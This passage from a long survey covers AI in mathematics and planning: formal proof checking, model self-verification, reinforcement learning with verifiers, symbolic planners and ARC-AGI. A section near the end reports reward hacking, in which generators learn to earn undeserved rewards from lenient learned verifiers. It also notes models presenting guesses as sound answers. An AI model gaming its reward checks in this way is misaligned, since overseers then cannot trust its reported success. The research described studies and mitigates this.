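| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | OpenAI's AI | Lean | At least afterwards | In dispute |
| Yang–Mills, October 2026 | OpenAI's AI | A computer check, then five experts | At least afterwards | Earlier theory, review |
| Aaronson-Ambainis, November 2026 | System running an Anthropic model | Lean, then experts | At least afterwards | Problem, review |
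| Riemann, November 2026 | Alpöge and Claude | Lean and several independent checkers | At least afterwards | Guiding analogy, formal statement |

The English-language olympiad proofs, the unit distance proof and the Jacobian counterexample are the best evidence that a proof system isn't needed for discovery. None of these results had to pass Lean before reaching people. The August result about the zeros of the zeta function is similar, because Claude had its argument before the Lean version was finished.

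Advocates of hybrid systems can respond that these models may have learned to reason by working on problems that a program graded. But many automatic graders do not prove that an answer is correct, and no public comparison of models at this level shows that only those trained on formal proofs can make such discoveries.

The Riemann proof is harder to classify. Alpöge describes the ideas in ordinary mathematical language and mentions the formalization separately, which suggests that Lean was not the source of the main ideas. But an undetected early error can waste weeks of searching, so it helps a great deal to find out immediately when one of 1,000 lifts is wrong. Alpöge also could not personally vouch for everything Claude wrote. Nobody has documented the process, and the most that the public record supports is that formal checking was probably useful.

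The proof contains the kind of idea that Bach hoped to get from a dreaming model. A chain of √X theta lifts sounds like nonsense at first. But Claude proposed it after Alpöge had set up a close analogy, not through random variation, and in hindsight Alpöge wondered what else the chain's length could have been. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, whose coverage Torres summarizes, contrasts these months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Neither method resembles sampling at high temperature and throwing away 90% of the output.

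People also chose almost all of the problems, which a proof checker can't do. The August result is a small exception, since Claude was trying to do something else and its neural network recognized that the result was worth writing up.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalize to making AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including research on AI itself. If he is right, mathematics is only the first of many subjects where generating and testing answers will succeed. Williams also considers the opposite possibility, that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding plan can't be checked against axioms, so the proof gives little reason to prefer either view.

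### Were they needed to believe the results?

The unit distance and Jacobian results did not need proof systems, because mathematicians could read the first and check the second by calculation. The Riemann hypothesis did need one in November 2026. At ten pages an hour, one person would take 25,000 hours to read 250,000 pages, which is more than 12 years of full-time work, and would certainly miss things.

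A proof this long must also be extraordinarily reliable. In Rubinstein's check, the theorems depended on 1,484,729 definitions and results. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be only 23%. Real mistakes are not independent, and many can be repaired without affecting the conclusion. Even so, no human referee or language model is known to be accurate to one part in a million.

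On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a rival proof of the generalized hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. So language models can also be useful for criticizing ordinary written proofs, but their failure to find problems in 940 pages is much weaker evidence that a proof is correct than acceptance by Lean.

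The need for a proof system may be temporary in each case. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results of November 20 by how "digested" they are. The first, about a simpler set of fluid equations, has a proof that people can read. The second, Alpöge and Buckmaster's stronger solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, has a technically readable paper that needs proper writing up. The Riemann proof comes last because it then existed only in Lean.

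If mathematicians come to understand the Riemann proof too, they will have a reason to believe it that doesn't depend on Lean. In late November they didn't yet fully understand it. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, had written a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but doesn't prove any of them outright.

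Confirming that a formal statement says what mathematicians intend is becoming harder. The Riemann hypothesis takes one line once Mathlib has defined the zeta function. The classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof filled thousands of journal pages, takes far more. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard wrote on Xena that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant definitions carefully. He considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, because a list of groups with a mistake in it would probably be impossible to prove complete.

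## Can a neural network check its own work?

Neural networks can check their own work well enough to reach gold-medal standard in mathematics contests, but on open research problems they still approve many wrong answers. If a network could learn to test answers reliably, Joscha Bach's dreaming model would not need a symbolic prover, and the whole system could be built from deep learning.

### Early attempts at self-correction

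In 2023 many researchers hoped that an LLM could fix its mistakes if asked to look again. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They asked a model a question, asked it to review its answer, then asked the question again with the review added to the prompt. They did not tell the model whether its first answer was right.

Most scores fell when GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reviewed their own answers. On 200 grade-school word problems, GPT-4 went from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89% after two. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point on word problems, but on multiple-choice common-sense questions it dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. When GPT-3.5 changed its answer to a word problem, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake.

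Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that the experimenters had used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. GPT-4's score rose to 97.5% under this procedure, but the model wasn't checking its own work. Having copies of a model debate each other didn't help much either. Three debating copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83% on the word problems with nine responses in total, while choosing the most common of nine separate answers gave 88.2%.

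A model might recognize the right answer after failing to give it, possibly because checking an answer can be easier than finding one. For example, it is easier to confirm that 37 × 43 = 1,591 than to find the factors of 1,591. The models of 2023 could not reliably take advantage of this difference.

### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains from its own judgment. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged them, and the researchers discarded the answers it rated poorly. They define the generation-verification gap as:

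gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers

If 40% of all the answers are right and 55% of the answers the model kept are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. A gap of zero means the model's judgment adds nothing. If the gap is positive, a developer can train the model on the answers it kept, and the model should improve without outside help.

The smallest models had no gap or a negative one. For larger models, the gap depended on their size and on how they judged. In the most consistent method, the model explains its verdict and gives a score out of ten. With this method, the gap, measured as a share of the possible improvement, grew with the computation used in pretraining. (In the example above, the model gains 15 of a possible 60 points, or a quarter.) This supports the view that scaling makes networks better at checking themselves, even though every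 model most often gave itself ten out of ten.

The gap also depended on the task. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model was right 41% of the time, and judging its own answers raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point. To check who won a prize in 1962, a model needs the same fact it needed to answer the question.

More surprisingly, only the largest models benefited from checking their own answers to Sudoku puzzles. Checking a finished 4 × 4 puzzle only requires looking for repeated numbers, which a program of a few lines can do without mistakes, but the smaller models couldn't do it reliably and gained nothing. The biggest Qwen-2 model got 9% of all its attempts right, and about 26% of those it kept after checking.

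Repeating the process soon stopped working. On word problems, the gap almost disappeared after two or three rounds of training, whatever the size of the model. The models became more likely to be right on one try, but with many tries they solved fewer problems than before. Song and colleagues suggest that the models could not recognize rare right answers and so learned to stop giving them. That would be a serious problem for Bach's loop, where the valuable ideas are the rare ones. But the models dated from 2024 or earlier and had only learned to predict text, and developers have since trained models to check answers.

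### How does training with a checker work?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check replaces the model's opinion of itself. A common version works like this:

1. The developer chooses a question with a known answer, such as "What is the smallest factor of 1,591 greater than 1?"
2. The model writes several answers, each with its working.
3. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
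4. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.
5. It adjusts the weights so that the text of above-average answers becomes more probable and the text of below-average answers becomes less probable.

With four answers, one of them right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43:

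| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 43 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 13 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 1,591 (because it is prime) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

If two of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have received a push of only +1, so a rare success counts for more. If all four had been wrong, none would have beaten the average, and the model would have learned nothing from the question. The method also limits how far one update can move the weights and penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

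The program checks only the final answer, and training reinforces every word of a successful response equally. If a model reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out, training reinforces both mistakes.

The Chinese company DeepSeek documented this kind of training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started with a model that had not yet learned to reason at length and had it write 16 answers to each question. One program compared final answers with the known ones, and another ran code the model wrote on test cases. The model earned rewards for passing these checks and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. Training took 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million answers.

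The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American contest for school students. Taking the most common of several answers raised this to 86.7%. Although the training included no worked solutions, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to revisit earlier steps and try other approaches. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Rewarding right answers produced some of the self-correction that Huang and colleagues could not get by asking for it.

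Symbolic checkers graded R1-Zero's answers during training. The network might not have become so capable without them, but it doesn't need them when it runs. Its answers aren't guaranteed to be correct, because the reward only made correct answers more likely.

### Does this training add new abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarizes the main evidence for the second view, which comes from an earlier study that gave trained models and the original networks many tries at each problem. The trained models usually did better on a single try, but with many tries they often solved no more problems than the original networks, and sometimes fewer.

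The paper's explanation is that a model gets no reward from problems it never solves, which are exactly the ones for which it needs new ideas. Its argument is that some outside structure has to come first, and the claim in its title is that a curriculum can take a model beyond what the original network could do.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) says that the question is still open. It cites evidence that networks can already backtrack and check their work before any reinforcement learning, and that the training mainly teaches them when to do so. In another study it cites, starting the original network's answer with a short cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from training. The paper itself takes a middle position, concluding that reinforcement learning adds what its subtitle calls "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". This conclusion is based on one trained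 model and the network it came from.

In comparisons that allow many tries at each problem, lucky guesses probably make the original networks look better than they are, as they did for the smallest models in *Large Language Monkeys*. Every answer in the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one.

The two sides also seem to mean different things by "ability". Suppose a network solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, and training raises this to one in three. A researcher can fairly say that the network already had the ability. But a user without an answer key could not have found the one right answer among 10,000, so for that user the ability is new. The skeptical evidence matters more when the goal is original ideas. If training makes unusual answers disappear, a developer may have to generate those ideas with an earlier version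 of the model.

### Networks that grade proofs

An answer key can't be used to grade a proof, because the argument itself has to be judged, and unsolved problems have no answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a network, called the verifier, to grade proofs written in ordinary language. Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The verifier had to list any problems in a proof and predict the mathematicians' score.

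This let the verifier earn full marks by giving a bad proof a zero while reporting errors that weren't there. The team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported errors were real and justified the score. With its feedback, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier itself produced those figures, so they are not an independent measurement.

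The team then used the verifier to train a proof generator. When the generator had to write a proof and grade it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. So the team based 76% of the reward on the quality of the proof and 24% on the accuracy of the self-grading. A generator that writes a worthless proof and grades it as perfect earns 0. If it gives the same proof a zero and correctly explains why, it earns 0.24. The full reward of 1 requires a perfect proof and an accurate report on it. Many other tests of AI give no credit for admitting failure.

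For the hardest contest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It rewrote the best proofs to address the errors these checks reported, repeating the process for up to 16 rounds and stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. The proofs of the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and in its proofs of the other problems, it could usually identify the real errors.

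Repeated checking can make a weak verifier strong. If one check misses a fatal flaw 80% of the time, 64 independent checks would all miss it only about once in 1.6 million cases. But the same network does all the checking, and LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes. More checks won't help with a kind of error the network can't detect at all.

Results from other verifiers suggest that such blind spots are common. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier that accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all approve it. It scored 82.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, well above GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting, but that score still leaves room for many mistakes. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), researchers at Nvidia and elsewhere found that reinforcement learning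 improved their judges' scores on proofs but did not make them better at identifying solutions with correct final answers. They concluded that current models often reward good style or procedure instead of valid mathematics.

### Aletheia on research problems

Google DeepMind's research system Aletheia applied the same idea to harder mathematics. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts, which are all built on the company's Gemini model and work in ordinary language, without Lean. A generator proposes a solution, a verifier looks for faults and a reviser tries to fix them. They repeat this until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches its limit.

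Separating the verifier from the generator helped. Aletheia did better than Gemini Deep Think, which used the same underlying model without this separation, even when Deep Think had more computation. Feng and colleagues suggest that training may reward a model for presenting guesses as sound answers, or that a long chain of thought may make its conclusion look better supported than it is, which would give an advantage to a verifier that doesn't see it. Either would help explain why the models of 2023 did so badly when they reviewed their own answers.

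In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave Aletheia all 700 problems then listed as open on a website that collects Paul Erdős's questions (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia's verifier accepted 212 answers, which mathematicians then graded. Of the 200 they could settle, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

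| Test | Answers returned | Result for those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level proofs | 29 of 30 | 96% of the marks |
| PhD-level exercises | Fewer than 60% | More than 82% right |
| FirstProof (two runs of ten research problems) | 12 of 20 | 9 judged right, one of them disputed |
| Open Erdős problems | 212 of 700 | 63 of 200 technically correct, 13 as intended |

The problems in FirstProof came from mathematicians' own unpublished work. Aletheia's headline result of six correct solutions counts the better of two runs for each problem. One run got four right and the other five, and a user with only one run would not have known which answers to trust. On problem 7, the first run produced an invalid proof and the second produced a correct one that the team considered good enough to publish.

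That invalid proof contains a good example of an error that neural networks have trouble detecting. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an attempt to check the proof with a system based on GPT-5.4. The fatal mistake was well hidden, and the model had trouble constructing a precise refutation because suitable counterexamples were hard to find online and outside its existing knowledge. An unguided checker was also likely to flag an assumption that specialists in the field accept. To test whether the system could find the real error, the researchers had to remove a second, dependent proof and state the assumption explicitly.

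On the Lean community's online forum, Joseph Myers thought it fairly clear that AIs that formalized their own work could separate the 137 flawed answers to the Erdős problems from the 63 correct ones (Myers and Asher, 2026). He did not think they could decide whether the results were interesting. Lean would not have caught the other 50 failures, in which Aletheia proved something Erdős didn't intend. Where a question was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to choose the easiest reading. Feng and colleagues also point out that only a tiny share of research mathematics exists in Lean, so a system restricted to formal proofs has fewer known results to build on.

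Models have become much better at mathematics, but some of the strongest results still relied on formal checkers. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the Lean proof checker, not another network, verified its proofs.

### Can a generator learn to fool its verifier?

A neural network can check its own work, but it can also approve wrong answers. This risk is greatest when the verifier supplies the training reward, because training then strengthens the answers it approves by mistake. Researchers call this reward hacking, though the generator doesn't have to intend any deception. DeepSeek had seen this happen, so it avoided learned graders when it trained R1 to reason.

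In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), researchers trained a small network as a verifier and used it to reward another model's answers to math questions. At regular intervals, GPT-4o also graded answers to 1,000 questions. The two sets of grades stayed close for about 450 rounds, then separated sharply, a sign that the model was earning rewards it didn't deserve. This did not happen with a rule-based program, or with the small network before it was trained as a verifier. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, but it took no part in the training, so the model had no chance to learn its weaknesses.

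A better verifier reduces the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested networks that graded medical and scientific answers against checklists, and compared their judgments with those of a panel of stronger models. When the verifier was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on 76% to 82% of judgments, its rewards rose sharply during training, but the panel's scores rose much less and then stopped rising. With GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time, the two scores rose together. Even then, the panel judged that the trained model had not met 15% to 28% of the checklist items for which it newly gained credit.

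The type of error a checker makes matters as well as the number. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) started with a task that has an exact checker and created seven versions of that checker, each faulty at a single stage. Training on one that was too lenient lowered the true reward in every repeat, and a second lenient checker did even more damage. This is an argument for strict rules like DeepSeek's 64 approvals, though strict rules also reject more good proofs.

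Shao and colleagues' main defense in DeepSeekMath-V2 was to keep retraining the verifier, because a fixed verifier helps less as the generator improves. Song and colleagues found the same pattern when they paired different models. To retrain the verifier, Shao's team collected new proofs that were hard to grade, ran the verifier on each one many times, and used the meta-verifier to confirm the faults it reported. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human graders entirely. Its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks, but a proof with a flaw that the networks consistently miss would be labeled "correct" and used to train the next verifier.

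### How often do models know that they don't know?

Aletheia's results suggest that a neural network can catch its own failures in advanced mathematics roughly four times in five. Out of every 100 PhD-level exercises, Aletheia left more than 40 unanswered and got fewer than 11 wrong, so it declined to answer at least 78% of those it failed to solve. On the Erdős problems, it returned nothing for 488 and a fundamentally flawed answer for 137, so it withheld an answer in 78% of these failures.

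These figures are probably a little generous. When Aletheia returned nothing on FirstProof, it had sometimes run out of time instead of reporting that it had found no solution. Its verifier may also have rejected some right answers, and the Erdős figure leaves out the 50 questions Aletheia misread.

The two rates are almost the same, yet more than 82% of the answers to the exercises were right, compared with 32% of the answers to the Erdős problems. Few of the Erdős problems were within Aletheia's reach, so there were few right answers for the filter to keep. A model that is reliable on textbook questions may therefore be less reliable on harder ones, even if it is just as good at declining to answer.

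Looking up facts helps a model more than thinking about them again. Without a search tool, the model behind Aletheia often invented papers. After extensive training with Google Search, it seldom did, but it still made subtler mistakes, such as once citing a real 1976 paper for a "classical result" that the paper doesn't contain. Access to Python did little to reduce calculation errors, apparently because the model already calculated well.

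The evidence across models is mixed. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) reviews MIRROR, a test of how well sixteen models from eight laboratories can assess their own abilities. All sixteen had trouble predicting how they would do on tasks that combine several skills. A model's assessment of its ability in one field often didn't carry over to another field or change after feedback. Other research has found that a model's stated confidence rises and falls with its accuracy. Upreti and colleagues conclude that models may have useful signals about their own reliability and still not act on them.

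A developer can use those signals by adding a program that withholds any answer below a set confidence level. To choose that level, the developer has to compare the model's confidence with its results on questions whose answers are known. This works for trivia and textbook exercises. Open problems have few known answers to compare with, and a level that works on exercises may let through mostly wrong answers, as the Erdős problems show.

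## Do hybrids do better at planning, puzzles and robot control?

Hybrids often beat neural networks alone on tasks with exact rules, but some of the latest language models do as well on standard planning tests without symbolic help. When people can write the rules down, symbolic programs still usually need far less computing power, and they can guarantee that an answer obeys those rules.

### One round of LLM-Modulo

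Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that LLMs cannot plan reliably or check their own plans, but are good at suggesting ideas. In their LLM-Modulo design, a model proposes a plan and outside programs called critics look for faults in it.

Suppose there are three blocks on a table. C sits on top of A, and B stands alone. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A block can move only if nothing is on top of it, and only to the table or onto another uncovered block. The model proposes:

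1. Move C to the table.
2. Move A onto B.
3. Move B onto C.

A checking program called VAL carries out these steps on a symbolic description of the blocks. Step 3 fails because A is now on top of B. The system adds this error to the model's next prompt, and the model swaps steps 2 and 3. VAL accepts the new plan, so the system returns it.

The feedback can be as brief as "try again", or it can list every fault and suggest part of a better plan. Some critics may be LLMs that judge style, but a plan must also pass every critic that checks the hard rules. These rules are usually written in PDDL, a standard language for stating what each action requires and changes.

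In early tests, up to 15 rounds of feedback raised the success rate on block-stacking problems (Blocksworld) to 82%, compared with about 35% for GPT-4 unaided. The rate was 70% on delivery problems but only about 10% on a version of Blocksworld with misleading names. In that version, the model seldom proposed a workable plan for the checker to accept.

The same group then tried the design with o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024). Unaided, the model solved 98% of small Blocksworld problems but only 24% of 110 harder ones, which take at least 20 steps. With a checker and seven rounds of feedback, it solved 98% of the harder ones too, and the cost rose from $52 to $139. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, success rose from 13% to 44% and the cost from $43 to $203.

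A checker also protects users from plans for impossible tasks. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with no solution, it identified 27 as unsolvable and wrote a full plan for 54. The plan checker VAL would have rejected all 54 plans, though it could not have shown that no plan exists.

Fast Downward, a symbolic planner that searches through possible actions, was a better way to solve the simpler problems than either setup. It solved every problem in the standard sets in about 0.12 seconds each on a personal computer. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that such planners are far more efficient where they work, but recommend LLM-Modulo for problems too varied or loosely stated for a planner's input language.

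### Can newer models plan without help?

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested LLMs without tools and symbolic planners on 360 new problems of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks. The planners had a 30-minute limit. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, which solved 234.

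Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string to test whether the models relied on familiar words. GPT-5's total fell to 152, but Gemini's fell only to 231. Gemini's reasoning shows that it still recognized four of the eight kinds of problem, so it may have remembered how to solve them. But its total fell by seven on those four kinds and by seven on the other four, so memory probably explains little of its success.

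The planners were still much better at some tasks. One planner solved 34 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, while Gemini solved 16. Planners also typically need only seconds on one processor core, while LLMs use large clusters of chips and orders of magnitude more energy. Planners have a decisive lead when a plan has to be the shortest possible.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models with and without a symbolic planner. In the hybrid version, the LLM translates an English description into PDDL, a planner solves the problem, and the LLM can revise its translation up to four times. The first four tasks in the table are planning problems, and the last three are closer to scheduling.

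| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21% | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Logistics | 49% | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 33% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Logistics, disguised | 7% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| Calendar scheduling | 83% | 85% | 93% | 93% |
| Meeting planning | 85% | 81% | 84% | 84% |
| Trip planning | 5% | 3% | 98% | 98% |

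The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results on the planning problems but did not improve Gemini's. Without the planner, GPT-5.4 did much worse than GPT-5-mini, which averaged 77% even though it is a smaller and older model. GPT-5.4 may have run with little or no reasoning. If so, the planner made up for the lack of reasoning, and a longer chain of thought might have done the same.

A planner can also make results worse. On hard Sokoban levels, it lowered Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 76% to 68% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. A model that can solve a puzzle may still describe it badly in PDDL. Small differences between the scores in the table mean little, because GPT-5-mini graded the answers, and regrading the same answers changed some scores by as much as 12 points.

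Some kinds of planning remain hard for the newest models. On *MindTopo* (2026), a set of puzzles about spatial relations such as enclosure, GPT-6 Astra averaged 50% on the planning tasks. Even at the easy level, it scored 82%, while people scored almost 100%.

### Was the "illusion of thinking" real?

In June 2025 Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking* persuaded many people that reasoning models break down on hard problems. In it, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the models on four puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to almost zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but began to fail at around eight, which take 255. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the algorithm didn't help, even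 though they only had to follow it.

Alex Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus mostly wrote. Lawsen pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom, and six or more pairs can't do it in a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures.

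Lawsen also objected to making models write out every move. A 15-disk solution takes 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens, but the models were limited to 64,000 tokens. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, several models did very well on 15 disks, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

The point about unsolvable puzzles is decisive for those puzzles, but the point about length is weaker. By Lawsen's own calculation, 12 disks would fit within the limit, yet most models collapsed before nine. Lawsen suggests that they chose to stop early. The models could write the method as a program, but that program is a standard textbook example, and the difficulty was in carrying out the method without mistakes.

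*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) supports a position between the two. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they produced the solution in smaller stages. But they succeeded on solvable River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs. Even a puzzle that large can be easy. With a boat for four, two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is across.

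The collapse was therefore partly real for those models and the way they were prompted, but it was not a permanent limit on neural networks. GPT-4.1-mini later solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi when a program asked it for one move at a time and took votes. Symbolic help still made a difference in La Malfa and colleagues' tests, where GPT-5-mini solved 73% of the Hanoi problems alone and 91% with a planner.

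### Sudoku and the case for symbolic checks

In *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration*, Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue for symbolic checks when people can state the rules exactly, checking takes much less computation than solving, and breaking a rule has serious consequences. Their main example is Sudoku. The network SATNet solved 98.3% of puzzles with 31 to 42 digits filled in, as in its training data, but 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34. AKOrN, a newer network, solved 89.5% of the second group by generating 4,096 attempts for each puzzle.

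By contrast, NeurASP, a hybrid, obeyed every rule after training on just 25 examples. Its network only reads the digits in an image of the puzzle, and a symbolic solver fills in the rest. If the network misreads a digit, the solver still follows the rules but solves a different puzzle from the one in the image.

Kong and colleagues propose a system in which a network generates an answer, a program checks it, and a symbolic solver takes over if the network keeps failing. This is an odd arrangement for Sudoku because, by their figures, a network needs about 10 milliseconds, while a good solver needs about 42 microseconds for the hardest puzzles. The solver alone would be over 200 times as fast and just as reliable, so the network is useful only for reading the puzzle.

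The design makes more sense where exact solvers are slow. For delivery routes with time windows, one neural method broke the rules in 38% of cases. A newer method that repeatedly refines its routes cut this to 0.03%.

The paper gives three arguments against the view that scaling will be enough. The first is GPT-5's score of 33% on a difficult set of Sudokus, but newer models may do much better. The second is the theorem that hallucination is inevitable, but that theorem allows the truth to vary, and the rules of Sudoku are fixed. The third argument, which is economic, is the best. A simple program checks a finished grid in under a microsecond, so using a huge network for the job is wasteful. This shows that symbolic checkers are useful, but the paper's title makes a stronger claim.

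Kong and colleagues also say that a purely neural system would prove them wrong if it broke the rules in fewer than 1% of its answers on a test unlike its training data, with no outside checker or built-in constraints. A network might well pass this test, but it still could not guarantee that any particular answer follows the rules, and they say this guarantee matters most.

### What happened on the ARC-AGI tests?

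The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system works out an unfamiliar rule from very little experience, which is the ability François Chollet regards as intelligence. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows a few pairs of colored grids. The system must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example "fill every enclosed area with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. A system can test a candidate program by running it on the examples, so the puzzles suit a generator paired with a checker. The checker is not sound, however, because a program that fits every example can still be wrong on the new grid.

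Program search did best on the puzzles at first. In 2020 the winner of a public contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten grid operations. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle and favored those that reproduced the examples. This solved about 50% of a public set of puzzles, while GPT-4o solved less than 10% by answering directly. That December OpenAI's o3, which reasons in text, scored 76% on another set, and 88% with 172 times as much computation.

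The same thing happened on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from March 2025 on which o3 scored about 3%. Later that year, two independent developers used the model Grok 4 to generate and revise candidate rules. Eric Pang's system wrote them in Python and scored 26%. Jeremy Berman's wrote them in plain English, because many of the rules are awkward to express in code, and scored 29%. In February 2026 Google's reasoning model Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85%.

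ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with games. Leading models scored under 1% when it came out in March 2026, but by September GPT-6 Astra had scored between 62.7% and 99.9%, depending on the setup. On the first two versions, adding a search to a language model gave a large advantage for a year or less, until developers trained better reasoning models.

### Robots that solve the Tower of Hanoi

In *The Price Is Not Right* (2026), Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University compared a hybrid robot controller with π0, a vision-language-action (VLA) model. A VLA is a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Each system controlled a simulated robot arm that moved blocks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In the hybrid, a symbolic planner chose the moves and small trained networks carried them out.

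With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best vision-language-action model (VLA) 34%. With four blocks, which none of the systems had been trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the VLAs never did. The VLA used nearly 100 times as much energy as the hybrid in training and about 20 times as much when running.

Clumsiness probably doesn't explain all of the VLA's failures. Three blocks take seven moves and four take 15. If a robot completes seven moves 34% of the time and each move is equally risky, it should complete 15 about 10% of the time. The VLA's score of zero with four blocks suggests that it had not learned the rule for handling another block.

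This is good evidence for separating planning from movement in a task like this. It is weaker evidence that the planner must be symbolic, because a language model can easily work out seven or 15 moves in text and could pass them to the same small networks. π0 dates from 2024, and newer VLAs may do better.

### A higher score or a guarantee?

A checker can guarantee that the plans it accepts are valid, even if it doesn't raise the success rate. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through the checker VAL and counted only the valid ones. If a company used Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same way, it would get valid plans for 245 of the 360 problems and no plan for the other 115. The success rate would still be 68%, but nobody would act on an invalid plan.

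A hybrid can also score higher without guaranteeing correct answers. La Malfa and colleagues' system greatly improved GPT-5.4's results, but GPT-5.4 itself wrote the rules the planner used. The planner guarantees only that its plan obeys those rules, and the rules may not match the user's request.

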